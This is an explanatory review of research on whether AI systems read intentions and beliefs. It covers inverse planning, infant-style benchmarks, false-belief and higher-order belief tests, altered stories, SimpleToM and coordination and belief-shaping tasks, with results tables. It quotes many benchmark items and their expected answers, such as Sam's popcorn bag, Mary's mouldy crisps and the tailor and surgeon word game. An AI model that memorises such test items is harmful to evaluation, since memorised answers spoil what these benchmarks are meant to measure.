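A planner starts with a goal and looks for the cheapest way to reach it. *Bayesian inverse planning* works in the other direction: it starts with an action and calculates which goal best explains it, given what the action costs. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, wrote a program of this kind for the benchmark. Each straight move costs 1 and each diagonal move √2. For any goal g, the program calculates C(a), the total cost of reaching g if the agent begins with action a. It then assumes that agents usually, but not always, choose the cheaper option:

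P(a | g) = exp(−β × C(a)) / Σ exp(−β × C(a′))

The sum covers all the actions a′ open to the agent. The number β stands for the agent's efficiency. At β = 0 the agent moves at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably it takes the cheapest route. Bayes' rule then turns the probability of the action into a probability for the goal:

P(g | a) ∝ P(a | g) × P(g)

Suppose an agent with β = 1 stands at a fork. A red object is 3 steps away by the left path and 5 by the right. A blue object is 6 steps away by the left path and 4 by the right. An agent that wants the red object goes left with probability e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵) = 0.88, and one that wants the blue object goes left with probability 0.12. If both goals were equally likely beforehand and the agent goes left, the probability that it wants the red object rises from 50% to 88%.

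If moving a wall puts the blue object 4 steps away by the left path and 6 by the right, going left becomes the sensible choice for either object. The same movement then no longer reveals anything about the agent's goal, so the probability stays at 50%.

The same calculation gives a measure of surprise. Suppose the observer has seen the agent choose the red object eight times out of eight. With a uniform prior over the agent's possible preferences, the estimated chance that it will want red again is (8 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 90%. If the walls are in their original position and the agent goes right, that figure drops to 55%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat a large shift as surprise. They also measure shifts in the agent's estimated efficiency and how poorly the model fits the movement overall.

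Their program did far better than the three networks on most of the benchmark. The table gives the percentage of video pairs in which each system rated the unexpected outcome as more surprising, with both kinds of efficiency task combined.

| Task | Movement network 1 | Movement network 2 | Video network | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 99.7 |
| Multi-agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
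| Inaccessible-goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 99.7 |
| Efficiency | 88.8 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 96.0 |
| Instrumental-action | 67.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 98.5 |

The comparison is uneven because the program did not watch the videos. It received the position and identity of everything in the grid, and its designers had programmed in the rules of movement and what a key does. Its near-perfect scores also reflect closer agreement with the benchmark's answer key than with babies' responses, since they include tasks on which 11-month-olds showed no reliable difference.

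Results on AGENT, a benchmark Tianmin Shu and colleagues developed at about the same time, showed a similar contrast between networks and inverse planning. AGENT also tests whether systems expect agents to pursue objects and move efficiently, but it compares them with adults. According to Gandhi and colleagues, its training and test videos are more alike than those in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, and it leaves out multiple agents, inaccessible goals, tools and irrational agents.

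More recent work by Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, adds physics. They made animations of two trapezoids that push, carry and fight over circles, each with one of 36 possible goals. People identified the goals correctly 78% of the time and the relationship (friendly, neutral or adversarial) 89% of the time. An inverse-planning program called SIMPLE, which simulates forces and collisions, identified goals about as well as people did in three of the four kinds of scene. In the fourth, where the trapezoids compete for an object, it scored 59% and people scored 76%. A version without physics identified only 35% of goals even when the trapezoids weren't interfering with each other, partly because it couldn't determine whether a trapezoid was strong enough to move an object.

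A network trained on these animations misjudged the relationship in every competitive scene. It often mistook competition for cooperation, presumably because two agents pulling on the same circle move together. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025, also did poorly in these scenes, and its judgments agreed with people's much less than SIMPLE's did. But SIMPLE had an advantage because it appears to use the same kind of simulator that generated the animations. It also needs many simulations per scene, which makes it too slow to explain how people make such judgments at a glance.

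A network may need much less built-in knowledge than a full theory of planning. Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, trained two networks on scenes in which people and animals followed an object to its new place, while things such as suitcases repeated their old path. One network first learned to tell the two groups apart by whether they moved by themselves, and then predicted their behaviour almost perfectly after training on 640 examples. The other received the same frames without this step and reached about 60% accuracy, or 85% with the largest training set. The scenes were very simple, but the result suggests that the order in which a network learns concepts can matter as well as the amount of data.

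### General-purpose models

In 2023, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues found in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* that models that process images still fell short of people at understanding others' preferences. Treger and Ullman later tested eight such models on a version of Woodward's task. In one condition the actor is a person or animal, and in the other a pendulum knocks a ball or another inanimate thing towards one of the objects. The objects then swap places, and the viewer chooses which of two pictures shows what happens next. The viewer is expected to predict that a person or animal will go for the same object as before, but that an inanimate thing will go to the same place.

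Two hundred adults each watched one video. The table shows how often they and the models chose the *same object*, calculated from the published accuracies.

| | Person or animal | Inanimate thing | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75% | 19% | 56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 12% | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 10% | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 42% | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 6% | 31 |
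| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 51% | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 53% | −12 |

The difference between the two conditions is more informative than either score alone, because a model that always chose the same object would be right about every person and animal without distinguishing them from things. Four models clearly distinguished them, and four barely did or differed slightly in the wrong direction. Claude Opus 4.6 distinguished them but favored the old location so strongly that it was usually wrong about people and animals. GPT-5.2 tended to choose the object.

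Only Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no reliable difference from adults in either condition. The old claim that machines can't do what babies do in Woodward's task is therefore out of date, at least for this version of the task. But a quarter of the adults gave the "wrong" answer about people and animals, so a score above 75% does not necessarily mean better intention-reading. A model may also have learned the expected answer from descriptions of Woodward's experiment, which is well known.

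Some newer benchmarks compare models with children but reveal little about intention-reading. *BabyVision* (2026) has 388 questions on spotting small differences, following lines and paths, understanding three-dimensional structures and recognising patterns. A model that fails them may struggle to see who is doing what, but none of the questions is about why people act. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) covers a range of cognitive tasks, so matching children of a certain age overall is not evidence that a model understands people as well as they do.

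In a more direct test, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave 25 models 522 questions about ordinary images and videos. People can answer these questions without special knowledge. One asks, for example, why someone in a video stops running after a bus. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 93.1% for people. On the questions about social understanding, it scored 46.1% and people scored 89.1%. The social questions cover roles, norms and power as well as intentions and beliefs, so they don't measure intention-reading alone.

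Social understanding was the weakest of the four areas for 21 of the 25 models. But people also found those questions relatively hard, and GPT-6 Astra trailed them by only slightly more on these questions (43 percentage points) than on questions about physical space (41). Much of the problem may therefore be with interpreting images in general. When Guo and colleagues sorted the models' errors across all four areas, they attributed 53% to errors of perception, such as missing a decisive detail, and 41% to inferring something the image doesn't show. They attributed only 5% to faulty reasoning about facts the model had got right.

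The size of the gap partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions. They kept only 15% of the original set, and all reviewers had to agree on each answer, which favours questions that people find clear. Scores are also changing quickly, though not steadily. On the social questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.3%, GPT-6 Sol 22.4% and GPT-6.1 Sol 36.4%.

The difference between reading about an intention and seeing it is clearest in illustrated stories. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses stories based on a booklet that psychologists use to test children's theory of mind. A model passes a story only if it answers every question about it correctly. For some stories the text is enough to answer the questions, while for others the model has to use the picture.

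| | Intention stories, text sufficient (pictures also shown) | Intention stories, picture needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.2% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.7% | 24.4% |
| Adults | 66.7% | 40.0% |

The adult figures are only a rough guide because they come from eight volunteers, some of whom lost marks for answers that were too brief. The two groups of stories also differ in content, and adults did worse on the second group too, though the models' scores fell much further.

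In one story from the original booklet, Marie asks her father for the big cookie. There are three cookies in the kitchen, but he can see only the small and medium ones from where he is standing, so he will think the medium one is the big one. Most models, including GPT-5.4, predicted that he would pack the largest. When the researchers told the models that he had packed the medium cookie and asked why, they suggested, for example, that the big one might be too large for a snack, which would be a sensible reason if he could see all three.

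## How do language models score on tests of theory of mind?

Most tests of theory of mind for language models consist entirely of text. The best models now pass most of the standard ones, including the false-belief tasks that children typically pass at about four. They do especially well on questions about emotions, desires and indirect speech. They do worse when the answer depends on what someone can see from a particular place, or on a long chain of beliefs about other people's beliefs.

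### A false-belief item

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) used items like this one. A bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label but doesn't look inside.

The model then completes two sentences. In one, Sam opens the bag and sees that it is full of a missing word. The correct answer is "popcorn", and a model that gets it wrong has not tracked what is in the bag. In the other, Sam phones a friend to say that she has found a bag full of a missing word. The correct answer here is "chocolate", because Sam has only read the label. To get both right by reasoning, a model has to keep what is in the bag separate from what Sam has learned about it.

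A model could also get both right by repeating the label whenever Sam speaks, so Kosinski added three versions in which Sam's belief is true.

| Version | What Sam learns | What she tells her friend she has found |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | She only reads the label | Chocolate |
| Open container | She looks inside, then reads the label | Popcorn |
| Correct label | The label says "popcorn" | Popcorn |
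| Informed character | Her cousin tells her that the label is wrong, and she believes it | Popcorn |

Swapping popcorn and chocolate in all four versions makes eight stories with sixteen sentences to complete, and a model solved the task only if it completed all sixteen correctly. This strict scoring is justified because a model that always named the real contents, whatever Sam believed, would complete 14 of the 16 correctly (87.5%) without ever recognising a false belief. The drawback is that a single error fails the whole task. A model that got each sentence right 98% of the time, with errors at random, would solve only about 72% of the tasks.

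### Early results

Kosinski, a researcher at Stanford, first reported results in early 2023, in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. GPT-3.5 solved 90% of 40 false-belief tasks and GPT-4 solved 95%. Kosinski suggested that the ability might have appeared without anyone designing it, as a by-product of better language skills.

After criticism from reviewers and other researchers, Kosinski rewrote the items and added the true-belief versions. The same GPT-3.5 model that had solved 90% of the tasks now solved 20%, presumably because the original items had allowed shortcuts and the new scoring penalized every error. GPT-4 solved 75%. In the journal version, Kosinski (2024) compares GPT-4's score with that of six-year-olds in earlier studies, but the comparison is rough because those children took different tests. In a published reply, *Do large language models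 have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked for further tests of simpler explanations, such as learned associations.

Understanding false beliefs is only one part of theory of mind. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave three models five tests that psychologists use with people. The hinting test covers indirect requests, the faux pas test covers remarks that hurt someone by accident, and the "strange stories" involve situations such as lies and misunderstandings. The researchers ran each test 15 times per model and wrote new items to check that the models had not just memorised published ones. The table compares the models' results with people's.

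| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Near-perfect, like people | Near-perfect, like people | Near-perfect, like people |
| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hinting | Better | No reliable difference | Worse |
| Strange stories | Better | No reliable difference | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Worse | Better |

The last row is odd because the weakest model overall was the only one to beat people at recognising a faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and "no" is scored as correct. GPT-4 recognised that the remark would hurt Jill, but usually replied that the story did not make clear what Lisa knew.

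That reply is literally true. GPT-4 might have failed to infer that Lisa probably didn't know, or it might have inferred this without giving a definite answer. To find out which, Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 then answered every item correctly.

A model that always chose "didn't know" would have done equally well on the faux pas test, so the researchers wrote new stories in three versions. The speaker's remark suggested ignorance in one version, knowledge in another and neither in the third. GPT-4's answers shifted toward ignorance or knowledge to match the story, as people's did. LLaMA2-70B gave much the same answers whether the remark suggested knowledge or neither, and it reported an offensive remark in every story, even the harmless ones. Its high faux pas score therefore probably came from a tendency to assume ignorance.

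GPT-4's low score was mostly due to caution, and some of this caution remained with the new wording. When the remark suggested that the speaker knew, GPT-4 answered that it couldn't tell in 17 of 90 cases, and people did so in none of 298. When the remark gave no hint, GPT-4 was unsure in 42 of 90 cases and people in 28 of 303. A test that marks "unclear" as wrong can't distinguish a model that misreads people from one that reads them correctly but doesn't guess.

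### CogToM

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, January 2026) is a much broader benchmark, with 46 kinds of task, most of them adapted from psychology, and 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. It includes a written counterpart to Meltzoff's experiment on failed actions. In this version, a man swings a sword at some bamboo, misses and scratches a passing cat, and the model has to choose an action that would achieve what he wanted.

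The researchers tested 22 models released from July 2023 to late 2025. The Llama 2 models answered 45% to 55% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored above 80%. Scores differed greatly between tasks. Most scores for emotion, desire and non-literal language were between 80% and 95%. In a typical emotion question, a boy laughs along while his teacher reads out the mistakes in his essay, and the model has to say that he really feels sad. The gap between strong and weak models was wide on questions about beliefs and knowledge. The median score was about 20% on perceptual perspective-taking, which means working out what someone else sees.

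Two tasks make up that perceptual category. In one, people stand around a die with a picture on each face. The model is told which pictures are on opposite faces and must say what one person sees when the person opposite sees the sun. The other task describes a table with an object at each corner. From where "you" stand, a pencil and a mouse are in the near row, with a water bottle and an apple behind them. Someone standing to your left sees the bottle and the pencil in the near row, with the apple and the mouse behind them.

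The median score of 20% is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Some models may have kept choosing the view from their own side of the table, which is one of the options in the published example. Tong and colleagues see a basic difficulty with adopting another person's viewpoint, but a model could know that two people see different things and still rotate the table incorrectly. Neither task requires a model to work out what anyone believes or wants.

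The test conditions made such mistakes more likely, because models had to answer with only a letter and no explanation or reasoning. That matters little for the question about the boy with the essay, but the table question takes several steps, because each of the four objects has to move to a new position. The table task has 300 questions but only about fifteen different problems. GPT-5.1 failed to write usable new versions, so the researchers replaced the objects in five existing layouts, each with three questions.

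The median is also a poor guide to the best models. Tong and colleagues call perception a bottleneck for every model they tested, but nine of the 22 had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and only seven came out in 2025. For a frontier model, the most informative result is GPT-5.1's 62% on the See-Know task, which is about how characters' knowledge and behaviour depend on what they can see. That is far above 20%, but low for a model that scored over 80% overall. It is also consistent with GPT-5.4's mistake about Marie's cookies, in which it overlooked that her father could see only two of the three.

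### Comparison with children's ages

Tong and colleagues put six of the tasks in the order in which children usually master them, from infancy to about age six. The first is the Yummy-Yucky task, which tests whether a child understands that someone else may want a food the child doesn't like. The last is recognising hidden emotions. Qwen-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, scored 5%, 28%, 52%, 40%, 68% and 71% on the six tasks, in that order, so it did best on the ones children master last. GPT-5.1 did not reverse the order as fully, but it scored only 62% on See-Know and 96% on hidden emotions.

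The ages come from earlier research, and no children took CogToM. In the original Yummy-Yucky experiments, toddlers watched a person react to real food, while a model reads a paragraph and chooses between four sentences. A written version can be harder for reasons unrelated to understanding desire. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the order of difficulty differs between models and children than that any model lacks a toddler's understanding. Possible reasons for the different order include models' training text and their lack of a body.

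GPT-5.1's scores may be inflated because it drafted most of the questions and their proposed answers. Pairs of graduate students then answered the questions independently, and another researcher settled disagreements and removed faulty items. The paired students agreed on 86% of the hidden-emotion drafts, so GPT-5.1's 96% on the final set seems to reflect an answer key that stayed close to its drafts more than a superhuman ability. The overall advantage from drafting the questions was probably small, though, since Qwen3-235B did about as well as GPT-5.1 across the benchmark.

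Some low scores have more to do with the questions than with the models. One task is about what a blind or deaf person would make of an unfamiliar object, such as a stick that sounds like rain when turned over. Models averaged about 50%, but the students agreed on only 71% of the drafts, and the reviewing researcher found faults in 28%. The Yummy-Yucky task is a better example of a real gap in the models' ability, because the students agreed on every draft and models averaged only about 60%.

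### Tests that no longer separate models

By 2023, the standard false-belief test no longer distinguished between models. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B all had near-perfect scores, although they differed widely on irony and hints. CogToM has the same problem on a larger scale. Twenty-eight of its 46 tasks had already appeared in earlier benchmarks, and average accuracy on most questions from those tasks was between 90% and 100%, even with the weak models included. Most of the difficult questions come from the 18 new tasks.

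When models get nearly perfect scores, a test can't show which one is better. Such scores also raise the suspicion that the models saw similar questions in training. *EnactToM* (2026) adds that these written tests measure only whether a model can report a character's beliefs. Researchers have therefore turned to altered questions and to tests that require action, such as repeated games. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues used such games in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) and found that GPT-5 adapted to its opponents better than people did.

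### Beliefs about beliefs

Adding people also makes the questions harder. Suppose Anna puts her keys in a drawer and her brother later moves them to a coat pocket. Asking where Anna thinks the keys are involves one belief, and asking where her brother thinks that Anna thinks they are involves two. If Anna secretly watched him through the window, she knows the keys are in the pocket, but he still expects her to look in the drawer. More people make the chain longer, such as what Carl thinks that Anna's brother thinks that Anna thinks.

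In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) used seven short stories about events such as a surprise, a death or marital infidelity. Each story came with true and false statements about the characters' mental states. They count the respondent as the first mind, so an ordinary false-belief question is second-order. The table gives the percentage of statements judged correctly. The human score is based on the majority answer to each statement in a study with 29,259 responses.

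| Order | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| 3 | 95 | 95 | 93 |
| 4 | 73 | 79 | 82 |
| 5 | 82 | 77 | 98 |
| 6 | 93 | 71 | 82 |

According to the abstract, GPT-4 exceeded adults on sixth-order inferences. But the researchers used only 14 statements at each order, each presented in four ways, so GPT-4's 93% and the adults' 82% correspond to 52 and 46 correct answers out of 56. The researchers found that the difference was not statistically significant. The 2024 preprint also included the conclusion that the best models had a "generalised capacity" for theory of mind, which is missing from the published abstract.

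A question about what one person thinks another thinks may not require more reasoning just because it names more people. If Anna is standing beside her brother when he moves the keys, and each knows that the other is watching, the answer to every question about where one thinks the other thinks the keys are is the pocket. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the *effective order* of a chain of beliefs as the number of different events needed to settle them all. The effective order is one when Anna stands beside her brother. It is two in the version with the window, because her brother's own belief depends on his moving the keys, while his belief about Anna's depends on her having put them in the drawer.

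In Hi-ToM, an older benchmark, only 3 of 120 questions about four nested beliefs had an effective order of four. The sixth-order statements of Street and colleagues had an average effective order of two. This average is approximate because You and colleagues used a language model to label the events in the stories. But they also found that for 10 of 21 true statements with long chains, the story explicitly describes what one character thinks about another's thoughts. GPT-4's 93% is therefore weak evidence that it could follow six minds at once.

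In HopToM, a later test by You and colleagues, every chain needs as many events as it has beliefs. The team tested recent models in September 2026 with open questions and without extended thinking, the setting in which a model reasons at length before it answers. The orders in this table count only the characters' beliefs.

| Percentage correct | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
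| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| People | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

Most of the models did at least as well as people at nearly every order, though they were far from perfect. The human figures come from only 20 participants, who answered questions about three stories without being able to reread them, so they mainly reflect how hard the questions are to answer from memory. Extended thinking helped the models considerably. With it, the four averaged 60.5% on fourth-order questions and 57.9% on fifth-order ones when the stories were told as prose.

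Wrong answers were often correct answers to a simpler question. In Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model whose workings the researchers could examine, 75% of the errors on fourth-order questions matched the answer for a shorter chain of beliefs, as if the model had stopped partway. The model became much less likely to give that wrong answer when You et al. hid the paragraph that determined it, but hiding the paragraph that determined the correct answer made almost no difference.

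Changing the question format affected some models far more than others. When You and colleagues offered seven possible answers instead of asking open questions, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 34.0% to 92.4% on questions about the prose stories, which included some easier control questions. GPT-6 Sol's score rose only from 55.4% to 58.3%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 36.2% to 30.0%. GPT-6 Sol was 21 percentage points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on open questions and 34 points behind it on multiple choice, although the stories and correct answers were the same.

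## Do high test scores carry over to new situations and to action?

*Transfer* is success on new material, or in a new form of task, after success on a familiar test. Language models that score high on theory of mind tests have shown uneven transfer. In 2023, small changes to well-known stories made the best models fail. Some later models correctly answer that a shopper can't know about the mould in a sealed can of crisps, but then predict that she will report it. However, in one 2026 experiment, GPT-5 was about as good at giving characters particular beliefs as at answering questions about them.

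### Altered stories

The standard false-belief stories have circulated for decades, so a model may have learned how they usually end instead of how to work out what a character knows. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) tested this by changing the stories so that the usual answer became wrong.

Ullman altered Kosinski's story about Sam and the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the original version, GPT-3.5 correctly gave "chocolate" a 99% probability as the word for what Sam believes is in the bag. When Ullman made the bag transparent and stated that its contents were visible, GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" 95%, although Sam should now believe that the bag holds popcorn. It made the same mistake when Sam could not read (98%), when a friend she trusted had told her to ignore the label (97%), and when she had filled the bag and written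 the label herself (87%).

The answers also depended on details that have nothing to do with Sam. In the transparent-bag story, GPT-3.5 favoured "popcorn" when completing a sentence about what she loves eating, but an accidental double space in the story switched its answer to "chocolate".

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than an average score. A machine that gets a hundred easy multiplications right and then fails at 213 × 261 has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply, even though its average is 99%.

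In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) built a set of 183 questions from original and altered stories. In some stories, one character moves an object while another is away. GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the original questions of this kind correctly. It scored 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object lay on top of the containers instead of inside them. An older model, text-davinci-002, scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those two versions.

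The older model was not necessarily better at theory of mind. The correct answer in every altered version of this story is the object's real location, so a model that always named the real location would get every altered version right and every original wrong. GPT-4's scores of zero are more informative, because guessing between two containers would have scored about 50%. GPT-4 seems to have learned that people in such stories look in the wrong place.

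People may also make mistakes on altered stories. Neither paper gives human scores for them, so the size of the difference between people and models is unknown, though few adults would be wrong every time. Some alterations also add a step that has little to do with beliefs. In one, John comes home to a cat in a transparent box, and a model has to infer that he will see the cat. Ullman accepts that a mistake there may come from misunderstanding the scene. Kosinski's true-belief versions avoid this step by stating that Sam looks inside the bag. But misunderstanding the scene doesn't explain the failures on the stories with the trusted friend or the label Sam wrote herself.

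Newer models may also do better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) uses new versions of Ullman's stories, such as one in which a flower moves from a transparent bag to an aquarium, and concludes that reasoning makes models more robust on such tasks. However, Ullman's stories have been public since February 2023, so a model that passes close copies may have seen the originals in training. Tests with a different format are therefore more informative.

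### Predicting a partner and responding to one

A person who realises that an opponent in rock paper scissors always plays rock will start playing paper. Psychologists who test people can therefore ask only for the prediction and assume that people would act on it. The position paper *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers can't assume this about language models. It calls the ability to predict other people's behaviour *literal theory of mind*, and the ability to adapt to that behaviour *functional theory of mind*.

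They measure literal theory of mind by how often a model predicts its partner's next move correctly. For functional theory of mind they use *regret*, the reward a player misses by not responding in the best possible way. Over T rounds it is

regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

where r*ₜ is the reward the best response would have earned in round t and rₜ is what the player actually earned. In their version of rock, paper, scissors, a win earns 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The opponent plays the same move 100 times. A player who always makes the winning move has a regret of 0 per round, and one who chooses at random has a regret of about 1.

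| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |

Llama 2 70B predicted almost all of its opponent's moves but still played little better than chance. The models tended to play rock, paper and scissors about equally often. In game theory, this is a recommended strategy against an opponent who might do anything, but it works poorly against one who always plays rock.

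Riemer and colleagues' experiment put the models at a disadvantage by using separate prompts for the prediction and the move, so the model chose its move without access to its prediction. The models are also old, and GPT-5 did better than people in Sohail and colleagues' repeated games. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes a "knowing-doing gap" in language models generally, but that description is too broad if it covers every recent model and task.

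### Knowing, predicting and judging

The same gap appears in questions about everyday life. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, collected 1,147 two-sentence stories in which someone lacks an important piece of information. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model then answers three questions, each with two options:

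- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

The stories never state what Mary sees or thinks, so the model has to infer that nobody can see into a closed can. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that all three human annotators judged valid. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in a version that includes newer models. Guessing would give 50%.

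| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

GPT-5 was almost always right about what the person knew. But the difference between its first two scores means that in at least 34% of the stories, it was right about what the person knew and wrong about what they would do. It also predicted behaviour less accurately than o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model.

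Three of the five models scored worse than guessing when judging behaviour, so they were making a consistent mistake. GPT-4o called about 85% of these actions unreasonable, apparently because it judged people by facts they did not have. The word "reasonable" may have caused some of these errors, since buying mouldy crisps is a bad idea whether or not Mary knows about the mould. But the wording can't explain the errors in predicting what she will do next, and Gu and colleagues found that people answered the three kinds of question more consistently than the models did.

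Telling a model to think step by step helped less than one might expect. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned at some length about the danger of snakes but didn't mention that the neighbour can't see the snake. It concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control.

Reminding the models of their own answer about what the person knew worked better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% for predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% for judging it. GPT-4o's prediction score also rose, from 49.5% to 82.8%, but its judgment score reached only 42.2%, and Llama 3.1 405B's only 25.8%. The models therefore seem to struggle with predictions largely because they don't use relevant knowledge unless reminded of it, while some of them judge behaviour badly even with that knowledge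 in the prompt.

Some models released in 2026 still do poorly on these stories. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models on 891 SimpleToM questions. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 49.7% correctly, no better than guessing, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 67.0%. These figures combine different kinds of question, so they don't show which kinds the models got wrong. The models also had to reply with an option label, and the comparison leaves out the strongest models of 2026.

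Confidence was not a reliable guide to accuracy either. Jev, the model that mainly interested Chung and colleagues, gives a probability for each option. It gave one option a probability of at least 90% on about 47% of the questions in each of two theory of mind benchmarks, SimpleToM and ToMATO. Those answers were wrong 1.8% of the time in ToMATO and 34.9% of the time in SimpleToM.

### Choosing the same word

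Two friends who lose each other in a city without their phones may both go to the main station, because each expects the other to think of it. Game theorists call such a meeting place a Schelling point. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, based the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task on this idea. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win if they choose the same word without communicating.

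In one game the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". If both know the other's profession, "stitches" is the natural choice because it fits both professions. If only the tailor knows, the surgeon has no reason to think of sewing clothes and will probably choose "scalpel", so the tailor should choose it too. If neither knows, Rocca and colleagues expect both to choose "bicycle", which is unrelated to either profession. The instructions always tell both players who knows what.

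Rocca and colleagues ran ten such scenarios under each of the three conditions, with three different prompts. One prompt asked only for a word, another asked the model to think step by step, and the third, a guiding prompt, asked it to consider what each player knew about the other. This makes 90 games for each of 14 models, or 1,260 in total. The table shows how often both players chose the expected word.

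| Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players | Stitches | Near 100% | Less than half the time |
| Only the tailor | Scalpel | Near 100% | About 20–30% |
| Neither player | Bicycle | Struggled without the guiding prompt | About 10–30% with the guiding prompt, almost never without it |

When only the tailor knew, most failures happened because the tailor chose "fabric" or "stitches". The surgeon's part is easier, since a surgeon who thinks only of surgery will still pick the right word. When neither player knew, at least one of them usually chose a word from its own profession. In their written reasoning, the models often made mistakes about what the other player knew. In many other lost games, they described both players' knowledge correctly but still chose different words, which is another example of the gap between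 literal and functional theory of mind.

The results are better evidence about small models than about the best ones. Most of the 14 models were open and had 1 to 31 billion parameters, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only full-size frontier model. Gemini may have had an advantage because it had written the scenarios. It also played with a copy of itself, so both players had the same associations, unlike two people. Each success rate for one model, condition and prompt is based on only ten games.

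Rocca and colleagues did not test people, so it is hard to say how far "bicycle" is the right answer rather than the designers' preference. Some people might well choose "stitches" when neither player knows the other's profession, because it is related to two of the other words.

### Giving someone a belief

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether models can shape what characters believe by controlling what those characters see. The model receives a goal, such as making one character believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it is somewhere else. It can move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but it can't tell anyone anything. It might put the clock in the cupboard while the character watches, send her out of the room and then move the clock.

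Slater and colleagues tested six models and 40 people on a set of 600 tasks, which placed each of 120 goals in five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Some goals were about what one character believes that another believes, and a task could combine up to three goals. Each person did 15 tasks. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to do better than people.

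Slater and colleagues also wrote a question version of each task. In it, the model reads a story where the goal has already been met and answers questions about every part of it, so its answers can be compared with its actions on the same material. The percentages below, calculated from the published counts, cover the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Achieved the goal by acting |
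|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
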